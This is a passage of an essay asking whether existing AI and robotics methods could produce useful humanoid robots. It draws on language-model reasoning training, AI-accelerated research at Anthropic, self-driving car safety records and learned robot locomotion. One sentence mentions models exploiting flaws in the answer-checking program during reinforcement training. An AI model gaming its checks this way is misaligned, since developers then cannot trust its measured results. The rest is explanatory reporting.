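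Figures from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, allow a rough comparison of this kind of training with more pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his December 2026 article, lists four OpenAI models' pretraining losses and their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
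|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than GPT-4o, scored 10 points higher. The reasoning models o1 and o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 and 22 points higher. The comparison is imperfect because the models differed in other ways and the reasoning models used more computing for each answer. Still, it suggests that pretraining had not reached a ceiling in 2025, and that OpenAI's reasoning methods raised scores more than additional pretraining did.

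A single flat curve can also mislead, since someone who tracked only the loss would have reported a stall during a period of rapid progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several possible trends to four measures of ability and tested how well each trend predicted results it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the four measures, and the cause was reasoning models.

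### Was it a new idea?

Language models support the sufficiency view if rewarding correct answers was an old method applied at scale, because published methods were then enough to get past the slowdown. If it was a new insight, they support part of the stall view, because progress with the old recipe was slowing until a new idea sped it up again.

The reasoning models built on earlier work. Ronald Williams published a basic rule for making rewarded actions more likely in 1992. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large language models solve more problems when they write out the steps. OpenAI describes the reasoning models as a product of scale. It says GPT-4 turned out to be good at working step by step, which prompted the company to train the skill directly. If that is right, the method could not have worked much earlier, because a model can learn by trial and error only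 if it sometimes reaches a right answer.

On the other hand, several rich companies had strong reasons to try this, and they took about two years after Wei's result to make it work. They had to find out which problems to use, how to keep training stable and how to stop models from exploiting flaws in the checking program. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method in January 2025, only months after o1. This shows that the method was easy to copy once people knew it worked, but it doesn't show that the method was easy to find.

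On balance, reasoning models look more like an old method applied at scale than a new one. They required no new kind of network or theory of learning, and much of the work was experimenting that the sufficiency view counts as engineering. But someone who held that view in 2021 would probably have expected progress to come from larger models and more text, and would have been wrong about how it happened. Nobody could have predicted from the scaling curves of the time when reasoning models would arrive or how much they would add.

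Marcus's prediction held up less well than Thompson's. He later told Communications of the ACM that his essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence, a machine with broadly human abilities. Taken as a claim about scaling alone, that is compatible with what happened. But in the title he said that deep learning was hitting a wall, and reasoning models are still deep learning. Reasoning was one of the abilities on his list, and OpenAI says one of its recent models has produced groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. Marcus can fairly reply that the programs that check answers during training follow explicit rules. However, the symbols are mostly in the training setup, outside the network, rather than in the mixed design he recommended.

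Robots can't simply copy this success, because washing-up is much harder to check and repeat automatically than a sum.

### Better methods and more computing in 2026

Pretraining started to improve again in 2026, so even pretraining had not reached its limit during the three flat years. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen below 0.8, and the model that began solving open mathematical problems had a loss of about 0.76. The company attributes most of the steep improvement to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to AI automating some of the work.

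Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, states that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than a hundredth of what Thompson and colleagues calculated for cutting ImageNet errors to 5 per cent. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the industry clearly did not reach its present models by following the 2021 curve. Kaplan also calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

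Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, so reaching a given level of ability takes about a sixth as much computing each year as the year before. At that rate, better methods alone would provide the 500-fold gain needed to halve the error on the ImageNet curve in about three and a half years. Thompson and colleagues had also allowed for better algorithms, but their data showed only about a tenfold improvement in three years, a pace at which the same gain would take about eight years.

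The sixfold figure is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training settings made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, slightly less than a doubling each year. The experiment left out reinforcement learning and whatever companies keep secret.

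It may also have been too small to pick up some of the gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little for small models and a lot for large ones. In his invented example, a new network design saves about 10 per cent in a modest training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. In such cases no one can say how much of the progress came from the idea and how much from scale, since neither would have achieved it alone.

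Better data mattered about three times as much as better models, which may be the most useful of these results for the dispute over humanoids. Choosing and cleaning data is mostly patient engineering, which the sufficiency view allows for. It doesn't require a scientific breakthrough, although people have to discover which data works.

Progress has accelerated. In November 2026, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause, and estimated that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI in the research.

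METR gave several reasons for caution. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't examine the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

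METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this conclusion. Recent forecasters have erred in the opposite direction from those of 2021 and 2022. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

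### When AI helps to find the ideas

The sufficiency view rests on a thought experiment in which nobody has another important idea. That is harder to imagine now that AI systems built with existing methods help researchers develop new methods.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's interviews suggested people still lead the research at Anthropic and use AI as a helper, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Employees who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave this estimate little weight because the answers came from informal polls and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

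AI is weaker at deciding what to investigate. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is much worse than they are at the judgement needed to choose goals.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, points out that deep learning has a long history of simple insights that everyone missed for years. He thinks AI could find a flood of them for pretraining as early as 2027, because something similar has just happened in mathematics. He concedes that deep learning depends more than mathematics on experiments, which take time and computing even when the idea is good.

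If AI becomes a steady source of ideas, a stall becomes less likely. In the earlier example of the forecaster, halving the 20 per cent chance that new ideas fail to arrive in time would cut the overall chance of a stall from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. This would not support the strict form of the sufficiency view, because a humanoid that works thanks to an AI's idea still needed that idea. The view would also become harder to test, because fewer and fewer robots would run on the methods of any fixed year.

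The effect will probably be weaker on robotics than on language models. An AI can propose and run a thousand small training experiments on a computer overnight, but an experiment on how a robot hand grips a wet glass can only run as fast as the hand moves, and someone has to reset the glass after each trial.

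## Self-driving cars: early demonstrations, slow deployment and two ways of building the system

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for humanoid robots. They use learned software to act among people, and they have gone from impressive demonstrations to paid service, though this took much longer than their makers expected.

### The forecasts and today's service

In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led the Google project that became Waymo, said his 11-year-old son would be old enough to drive in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he never had to get a licence. The next year Ford promised to mass-produce a car with no steering wheel by 2021. Lyft's president, John Zimmer, expected driverless cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years, and thought that by 2025 owning a car would be as outdated as owning DVDs. Understanding AI (2026), which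 collected these forecasts, points out that you still can't buy a fully self-driving car.

Later forecasts were also too optimistic. Elon Musk told investors that Tesla's driverless taxis, called Robotaxis, would reach half the US population by the end of 2025. Jacobs (2026) notes in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that when the deadline passed, the taxis were running only in Austin, Texas, with an employee in each car.

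Self-driving car deployment has grown rapidly since 2024, although in 2021 the field's missed deadlines could reasonably have been seen as a stall. Waymo went from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, and from a few markets to 15, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that the company has more than 4,000 cars. Tesla had more than 1,500 driverless vehicles registered in Texas in November 2026, up from 42 in May, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

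These fleets still drive very little compared with ordinary traffic. Waymo added about 50 million driverless miles to its safety record in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace it would cover about 200 million miles a year, while Americans drive about 3 trillion. Waymo's cars also carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

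Driverless cars still have trouble with unusual situations. In May 2026 Waymo recalled vehicles after floodwater washed one off a road in San Antonio. In November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three drove into a construction zone and, the next day, another tried to get around police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market, according to *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian news report by Сега.

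### Two designs that have moved closer together

In a modular car, separate programs find vehicles with the camera, find them with radar, combine the results, locate the lanes, choose a manoeuvre and control the wheels. An end-to-end car uses one neural network for all of these tasks. People usually describe Waymo as modular, and Tesla and the British company Wayve as end-to-end. Wayve says its system doesn't depend on high-definition maps or hand-coded rules, according to The Free Press Journal's *Wayve, Uber Launch London's 1st Self-Driving Taxis With Human Safety Drivers* (2026).

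That description of Waymo is out of date. Waymo's researchers built a prototype called EMMA on Google's Gemini model. It turned raw camera data directly into planned paths, but it was poor at spatial reasoning and needed too much computing power for commercial use. Waymo kept refining the approach. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo's commercial cars now run on a foundation model that the company trains end to end.

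Waymo has kept two things that a pure end-to-end system lacks. The first is a readable description of the scene inside the model, including the objects and the layout of the road. According to *Waymo Safety Methodology*, a set of notes on the company's publications, the training signal passes through the whole model, but engineers can still use this description for safety checks. The second, which Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) calls a validation layer, is a separate program in the car that checks every path the model proposes.

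In an August 2026 blog post, Waymo (2026) moved closer still to its rivals' approach by recommending fewer and larger models, which learn what is relevant from data instead of relying on engineers' assumptions. But it rejected pure end-to-end driving as a black box whose decisions are hard to understand. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car can't simply try again. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, because a cheaper shortcut would help its competitors catch up.

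Tesla has become more like Waymo mainly in how it runs its service. It launched with employees on board, keeps its driverless cars mostly to limited areas and slow streets, and has remote staff to help them. Its neural network is getting larger, and Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that the planned version 15 has roughly ten times as many parameters as earlier ones. The two companies' remaining technical disagreement is therefore less about whether to train the driving model end to end than about whether a separate system should check its output.

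### Crash records and human help

Waymo has by far the longest record. It reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with its estimate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports a 95 per cent lower rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death. The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human estimate excludes freeways, and Waymo raised it to allow for injuries that drivers don't report to the police.

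An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, found a similar gap. Over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Results varied by city, and in Austin the Waymo cars crashed 4 per cent more often than people did. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of Waymo's advantage may come from automatic emergency braking. This is a fair reason to doubt that the software drives better than a careful person in a new car, but Waymo's cars still crashed less often overall than human drivers did.

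Tesla reports no injuries in 3.1 million driverless miles between January and October 2026, and estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) explains that Tesla counts an injury only if its car made the first contact. Tesla therefore left out a crash that Waymo's method would count, in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped Robotaxi and someone went to hospital. The distance is also short enough that a fleet with Waymo's injury rate would have only about two injury crashes, and a one-in-eight chance of none. Tesla's figures are encouraging, but they can't show which company's cars are safer.

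Its earlier record was worse. Jacobs reports nine crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, even with safety monitors on board. Most of its crashes have happened at low speed. In the 43 Robotaxi crashes in federal records by November 2026, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026).

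Companies also differ in how their staff help cars remotely. Tesla's staff can drive a car themselves, but Tesla told regulators that they do so only below 10 mph, to reposition it or get it out of a difficult spot, according to SelfDrivingCars360 (2026). Cars crashed twice while staff were driving them remotely, once into a metal fence and once into a construction barricade. Remote workers at other companies usually advise the software and leave the driving to it, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Crash records don't show how often these cars needed help, so they overstate how well the software would do alone.

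Wayve is at an earlier stage. It began public rides in London with Uber in September 2026, with authorisation for 15 cars and a safety driver in each. The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* reports that an operator briefly took over near Big Ben during a demonstration for journalists, and that the companies could not say when they would remove the safety drivers. One takeover on one drive is too little evidence to estimate how often operators intervene. Because its cars still carry safety drivers, Wayve, the most thoroughly end-to-end of the three companies, has not yet provided a test of driverless service.

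### Why end-to-end training might need more examples

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye, made a theoretical case against end-to-end driving. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, they argued that a modular system can need exponentially fewer examples than an end-to-end one when failures have to be extremely rare.

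The paper first considers testing. Suppose a car may fail in at most a fraction ε of situations, and engineers want to distinguish a car at that limit from one that fails twice as often. Even the worse car fails on average only once in every 1/(2ε) situations, so a test with far fewer situations will probably contain no failures by either car. The number of test examples therefore has to grow in proportion to 1/ε. If ε is one in a billion, engineers need roughly a billion examples. The paper predicts that training will take several orders of magnitude more, but does not prove it.

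In a modular car, a crash can require several things to go wrong at once. The camera has to miss a vehicle, the radar has to miss it too, and the vehicle has to be in a dangerous position. If these events are nearly independent, their probabilities multiply:

P(all T events) ≤ c^T × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Here p₁ to p_T are the chances of the separate events, and c limits how much likelier each one becomes when the earlier ones have happened. If three events each have a one-in-a-million chance and c is 1.1, the chance of all three is at most about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Engineers can calculate this limit without seeing a crash, because they only have to measure the separate events, which are far more common.

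By the paper's formula, if engineers test three safeguards on about 16,000 labelled examples and see no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that each fails less than once in 1,000 situations. If c is 1.1, all three fail together less than about once in 750 million situations. Testing an end-to-end car to the same standard would take billions of examples.

But the result depends heavily on the safeguards failing almost independently of each other. If something like a violent storm disables all three in one situation in 100,000, the car fails at least that often, which is thousands of times more often than calculated. To discover this, engineers need enough examples to include such storms, so checking for independence requires much of the data they had saved on testing.

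The proof also excludes failures that happen when every module works. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a tyre exploding and assume that such cases are very rare. A more ordinary example is the Waymo that tried to get around the police cars. It had apparently detected them but didn't behave as if it understood what they were doing.

Later systems support part of the argument. Waymo has driven 271 million miles and still doesn't have enough data to report a separate rate for fatal crashes, which is the 1/ε problem in practice. Its validation layer is also the kind of safeguard the theory supports, because the car follows a bad path only if the model generates it and the checker fails to reject it. But engineers can add independent checks to a model trained end to end, as Waymo does, without designing every stage of the driver by hand.

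More recent theory suggests a smaller penalty for leaving out intermediate labels. It covers programs that apply the same learned rule T times in a row, as a language model does when it writes out its reasoning. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that if the training examples show every step, the number needed doesn't grow with T. If they show only the final answer, the number can grow in proportion to T, so a task with ten steps might need ten times as many examples, which is a large increase but far from exponential. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) adds that finding the right rule from final answers alone can also become computationally hard.

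Sometimes learning only the final answer takes fewer examples. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a set of rules that differ in their first step but always give the same answer after the second. A program may need a great many examples to learn the first step, but none to learn only the answer. Similarly, a car doesn't have to know a tree's species to avoid it. These proofs apply to driving only by analogy, but they show that neither approach always needs less data.

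### Waymo's scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), all at Waymo when they did the work, measured how much driving models improve with scale. They used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. They trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. Each model received five seconds of history and predicted how the car and the road users around it would move over the next 11 seconds.

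Prediction error fell roughly as a power law as computing increased. The best model size grew as computing to the power 0.63, and the best number of examples as computing to the power 0.44. With ten times the computing, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. These exponents describe how to divide a computing budget, whereas b in the earlier formula measures how fast failures fall. The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing, so driving needed relatively more data.

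The team also tested whether better prediction led to better driving. They had the models drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time, and counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as computing increased. This is encouraging for robot builders, who have found that a lower loss does not reliably predict success at a task.

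The curves were starting to flatten, and a power law with a floor fitted them better than one without. This is weak evidence for the stall view, because the amount of computing varied by only a little more than a factor of 100 and Ignatov's work on fitted floors gives reason to distrust such a result. Baniodeh and colleagues suspected that the dataset was too small, that many examples overlapped, and that the models received too little information about the scene. The models' input was not camera images but a simplified list of road lines, traffic lights and moving objects produced by other software. If that list caused the floor, the limit came from a hand-designed boundary between modules, and end-to-end training might lower the floor.

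One earlier study tested a family of end-to-end models on 30,000 hours of driving. According to Baniodeh and colleagues, it also found that performance followed a power law in the amount of data, and that adding more examples of rare situations brought large gains. Scaling studies so far show no clear sign that end-to-end driving stops improving, but none extends to failure rates as low as a driverless service needs.

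### Is robot manipulation where driving was in 2015?

The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins wrote that learned robot manipulation now feels "like it felt in 2015 in self-driving cars", according to Understanding AI. They meant this partly as praise, and also called the recent progress a real breakthrough. Robots now routinely fold shirts, which seemed practically impossible five years ago. But if humanoids take as long as cars did, in about 2037 they will work unsupervised in a limited number of places and still struggle with rare situations.

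The history of self-driving cars supports a prediction of long delays better than one of a stall. It doesn't confirm the sufficiency view either, because researchers kept developing new methods. The transformer, the type of network used in Waymo's scaling study, dates from 2017. So nobody knows whether the methods of 2015 would have been enough with more data and computing.

Humanoids have one clear advantage over self-driving cars: most of their mistakes do less harm. A car that misjudges a junction can kill someone, while a robot that drops a sock can try again. Under a power law, tolerating more failures greatly reduces the data a robot needs. The advantage shrinks when a heavy robot works near children or handles boiling water, and a robot with legs can fall on someone if its motors stop.

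Self-driving cars have an advantage over humanoids because their tasks vary less. A car has to control little more than its steering and speed, its job is much the same in every city, and it mostly has to avoid touching anything. A humanoid has to coordinate many joints and constantly handle objects that respond differently when picked up, such as a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water. Driving companies could spend a decade on one skill, but a humanoid would never become general if each chore took that long to develop. Humanoids therefore depend much more on transfer, meaning success with objects and tasks that were not in the training data.

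Cars also had a better supply of data, because people were already driving and engineers only had to add sensors and record the driving. Waymo's study used more than 100 times as many hours of data as the largest open robot dataset contained as of September 2026, though some robotics companies have larger private ones.

Another result in the same study is more encouraging for robots. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of other road users, then tested them on Waymo's own car. The models did reasonably well, and ten miles of other road users' movements were worth two to three miles of the car's own recorded driving. A similar ratio for robots would support Jang's expectation that they can learn mostly from recordings of people. But Waymo's recordings come from the car's own sensors and show other vehicles that steer and brake much as it does. A robot with a two-fingered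 gripper has less in common with a person recorded peeling an orange.

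## Walking and running: where existing methods worked

Ten years ago humanoid robots were best known for falling over. In August 2026 one ran 100 metres faster than any human ever has. Engineers made this progress mostly with training methods published by 2022, which makes legged movement the strongest case for the sufficiency view.

### Balance from equations

Before learning took over, engineers planned each step with simplified physics. One model that *Advancements in humanoid robot dynamics and learning-based locomotion control methods* (2025) describes treats the robot as a single mass at a constant height. It gives the point on the ground where the tipping effects of gravity and acceleration cancel out:

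p = x − (z ÷ g) × a

Here x is the horizontal position of the mass, z its height, a its forward acceleration and g the strength of gravity. If the mass is 0.9 metres up and accelerates forward at 1 metre per second squared, p is about 9 centimetres behind the mass. The robot stays upright as long as p lies within the area its feet cover, so the controller plans movements that keep p there. That works for careful walking on flat ground. A runner has both feet off the ground for part of each stride, so engineers needed a different model for running, which treats the legs as springs.

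Roboticists have largely stopped using such models to control legs. Scott Kuindersma, who recently left Boston Dynamics after many years, says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that a policy trained by reinforcement learning now handles balance and coordination.

### How a humanoid learns to walk

Training takes place in simulation, where a graphics processor runs thousands of copies of the robot at once. The policy typically acts 50 times a second for each copy. Each time, it receives the copy's joint angles and speeds, the tilt and rotation of its body, the policy's last action and a commanded speed. It then outputs a target angle for every joint, and a simple motor controller works out the force needed to reach that angle. At first the robots fall over. An attempt ends when any part of the body other than the feet touches the ground.

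*CoRe-MoE* (2026), which trained a humanoid to walk on several kinds of terrain, rewards speed with a typical formula:

speed reward = exp(−(actual velocity − commanded velocity)² ÷ σ²)

The score is 1 when the robot moves exactly as commanded, and σ sets how fast the score drops as the error grows. If σ is 0.5 metres per second, a robot that is 0.5 metres per second too slow scores 0.37. The paper multiplies this score by 2 and adds 3 points for every moment the robot stays up. With only these two terms, a robot could earn most of the points by standing still, so another term subtracts points if it doesn't move when commanded to.

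Researchers used to need more than 20 such terms. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues needed fewer than ten in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025). They also started with small penalties for awkward movement and raised them as the robots learned to stay upright longer.

A policy trained in only one simulation tends to fail on a real robot, because no simulation matches reality exactly. Engineers therefore vary the simulated physics at random during training. In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), the friction coefficient ranged from 0.3 to 1.0, the torso of the 33-kilogram robot was up to 1 kilogram lighter or 3 kilograms heavier than normal, and a push every five seconds changed its speed by up to half a metre per second. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also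 made the simulated motors respond late, and lengthened the delay as training went on. The policy must learn a way of walking that works across all these conditions, which will include those of the real robot if the ranges are wide enough.

In the 2026 energy-efficiency paper, 1,024 simulated copies of the robot ran for about 369 million time steps in total, equivalent to 85 days of walking for a single robot. Seo and colleagues trained a walking policy in 15 minutes on one gaming graphics card. Fast training helps because the first attempt on a real robot usually exposes an error in the simulation, and engineers must correct it and train again.

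A reward for speed and balance doesn't make a robot move like a person, so many teams add recordings of human motion. One approach rewards the policy for matching the recorded pose at each moment. Seo and colleagues used it to teach a dance lasting more than two minutes to a real Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid. The other approach trains a second network to tell recorded human movement from the robot's, and rewards the policy for movements that the second network rates as human.

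Neither walking nor running needs many recordings. In *Chasing Autonomy* (2026), Olkin, Compton and colleagues adjusted a single human demonstration to fit the physical limits of a G1 robot, which then ran outdoors at up to 3.3 metres per second. *SPRINT* (2026) used five recorded motions to reach 6 metres per second on the same robot model, with no further training on the real robot.

### What changes at a sprint

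Making a humanoid run faster takes more than raising the commanded speed. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.8-metre humanoid that ran 100 metres in about 14 seconds. Their paper, *Push the Limit*, describes three problems that arose above walking pace.

Above about 4 metres per second, each footfall twists the torso from side to side. The usual reward for turning compares the body's rotation at each instant with the commanded rotation, so it penalises a twist that the robot can't avoid. The policy then either slows down or stops turning. Huang and colleagues instead based the reward on the robot's direction of travel, which changes much more slowly. The robot then learned by itself to lean into bends by more than 25 degrees.

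The twisting also made the sensor readings swing rapidly. A plain network that received the recent readings as one long list levelled off near 6 metres per second in simulation. A network with attention, the mechanism that transformers use to relate items in a sequence, reached the commanded 6.5 with slightly fewer parameters. When a single network scored how human all the movements looked, the robot stood still instead of turning on the spot, because standing also looked human. Using a separate scoring network for each skill fixed this.

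Anyone who had tested only the plain network might have reported a limit of 6 metres per second. Exceeding that speed took thought, but the attention design and the separate judges both came from earlier papers on legged robots.

### From 21.5 seconds to 8.64

Results from the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing give the clearest measure of how quickly robots' running has improved. The table combines figures from Beijing News' *机器人中短跑一年内全面超越人类* (2026) with the 100-metre final result from AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026).

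| Race | Winning robot, 2025 | Winning robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 m | 1 min 28.03 s | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 6 min 34.40 s | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26.00 s |

No one steered the sprinting robots. The Beijing Municipal Government (2026) announced in April that the 100 metres would be fully autonomous. Beijing Youth Daily's *第二届世界人形机器人运动会｜“天工”机器人为何能屡破赛事纪录* (2026) reports that, according to the winning robot's developer, only the 100-metre and 400-metre obstacle races were exempt from full autonomy.

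Baptista reports in *After outrunning Usain Bolt, China's robot champion races towards real-world work* that the winner, Tiangong Ultra, brought three running policies trained in simulation. Its engineers used a different one in each round, and its time fell from 9.39 seconds in the preliminary to 8.86 in the semi-final and 8.64 in the final. Training was only part of the improvement since 2025. The robot also had stronger and faster joint motors, a power supply that could deliver more energy at once, and better cooling. In 2026 it located itself on a map instead of following the painted lane lines, as it had in 2025.

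These are the best runs of machines that engineers repaired between races, so they are weak evidence of how reliable the machines are. On the morning of the final, the team tried a newly trained policy that had worked repeatedly in trials, and it failed on the competition track. Differences between individual robots of the same model also caused problems.

### Did running need a new idea?

Most of the training recipe was several years old by then. Researchers published methods for training with randomised physics in 2016 and 2017, the most common reinforcement learning algorithm for robots in 2017, and an influential method for imitating recorded motion in 2018. Software for simulating thousands of robots on one graphics processor followed in 2021 and 2022. The training methods published by 2022 were enough for a humanoid to outrun people.

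Legged robots did need an important mechanical idea, electric motors that give way under impact. Sangbae Kim of MIT, whose laboratory developed such motors, calls the hardware "the enabler". He told Quanta Magazine that people had tried reinforcement learning on legged robots before, but that robots with conventional motors broke whenever something went wrong. The motors that give way became cheaper and more widely available over the past decade.

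The success is also stronger evidence for learning in general than for training a whole robot end to end. A running policy maps joint sensor readings directly to joint targets, but other software determines where the robot goes. Olkin and colleagues put their policy inside a conventional system, where separate perception and planning programs steered the robot around obstacles. So far, the results on walking and running show that a learned network can replace one difficult stage of a modular robot.

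### One policy for a thousand bodies

A policy trained for one model of robot usually works only on that model. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) tested whether training on many different bodies would produce a policy that could control a new one. The researchers generated 1,012 simulated robots: 348 humanoids, 332 with four legs and 332 with six. The robots differed in the size of their limbs, the number of knees in each leg and how far their joints could bend.

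The team trained a separate expert policy for each body by reinforcement learning, which took about five days on 160 graphics processors. They then recorded the experts and trained a single network to imitate them. That network also received a description of each joint, so it could control robots with different numbers of joints. The team held out about a fifth of the bodies for testing and repeated the experiment with 5 to 100 per cent of the rest.

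Training on more bodies improved walking on unfamiliar ones, and in some cases doubled the total reward. For four-legged and six-legged robots, the gains levelled off at around 100 bodies. Humanoids were still improving at the largest number of bodies used, probably because two legs are harder to balance on. Adding more recordings from a small set of bodies helped much less. With 5 per cent of the bodies, quadrupling the data brought the policy nearly to its best performance, and further data added almost nothing.

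As with robot arms, variety mattered more than quantity. The study measured reward, which combines speed, stability and smoothness, so it doesn't show how much each extra body reduces falls.

The policy trained on all 817 training bodies also worked on two real robots that were not among them. A four-legged Unitree Go2 walked on grass, cobblestones and gravel, and walked with a steady limp when the researchers restricted one knee. The policy transferred less well to the humanoid Unitree H1, which walked on a flat laboratory floor with rubber mats but stepped sideways more slowly than in simulation. All the simulated training was on flat ground, and the bodies within each class had the same type of motor, so the study does not show how well this would work on stairs or very different machines.

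### Why simulation suits legs better than hands

"The floor doesn't do anything," Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI. A foot presses on something large, stiff and fixed, so simulating the contact mainly requires the ground's height, slope and slipperiness, all of which engineers can randomise. Small errors do little harm because the robot can correct its balance with the next step. The reward is also easy to calculate, since the robot's speed and whether it is upright are always available in the simulator. Many walking policies don't use cameras, so their simulated world doesn't have to look real.

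Handling objects is hard to simulate because a hand changes whatever it touches. A program simulating someone picking up a half-full bag of flour has to calculate how the bag folds, how the flour shifts and where the fingers slip, and each new object adds different unknowns. Randomising these in training may miss the one that matters, or make the task so varied that the policy learns nothing useful. Success at walking and running is therefore weak evidence about handling objects. Robots could learn to walk and run from almost unlimited simulated practice, so they didn't face the shortage of data on which much of the stall argument depends.

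### What more training could fix

In 2026, Quanta Magazine asked two researchers whether their companies' humanoids could manage any set of stairs or any doorway. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes the Digit robot, answered "Not reliably." Kuindersma, speaking about Boston Dynamics' Atlas, said he didn't think the problem was totally solved.

The difficulty is getting a robot to climb any stairs. Tiangong Omni, a smaller relative of the champion sprinter, has climbed from the first to the 17th floor of its developer's headquarters, according to Baptista, but that is only one staircase, and others may be steep, worn, curved or covered in boxes. A robot needs to see them, which brings back the problem of making simulated images realistic. *CoRe-MoE* deals with this by adding noise to the simulated depth readings. Simulating more varied stairs is a plausible remedy, and no physical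 obstacle seems to rule it out. Doors are harder because the robot also has to control the force of its hand while keeping its balance.

Robots at the Games were much slower over obstacles than on flat ground. Omni won the flat 400 metres in 45.66 seconds but took 4 minutes 11.44 seconds to win the 400-metre obstacle race, about five and a half times as long. The obstacles included seesaws, swinging tyres, crossed slopes, a low net and a platform, according to the Hong Kong journalist 吳 in *天工機械人運動會亮眼*.

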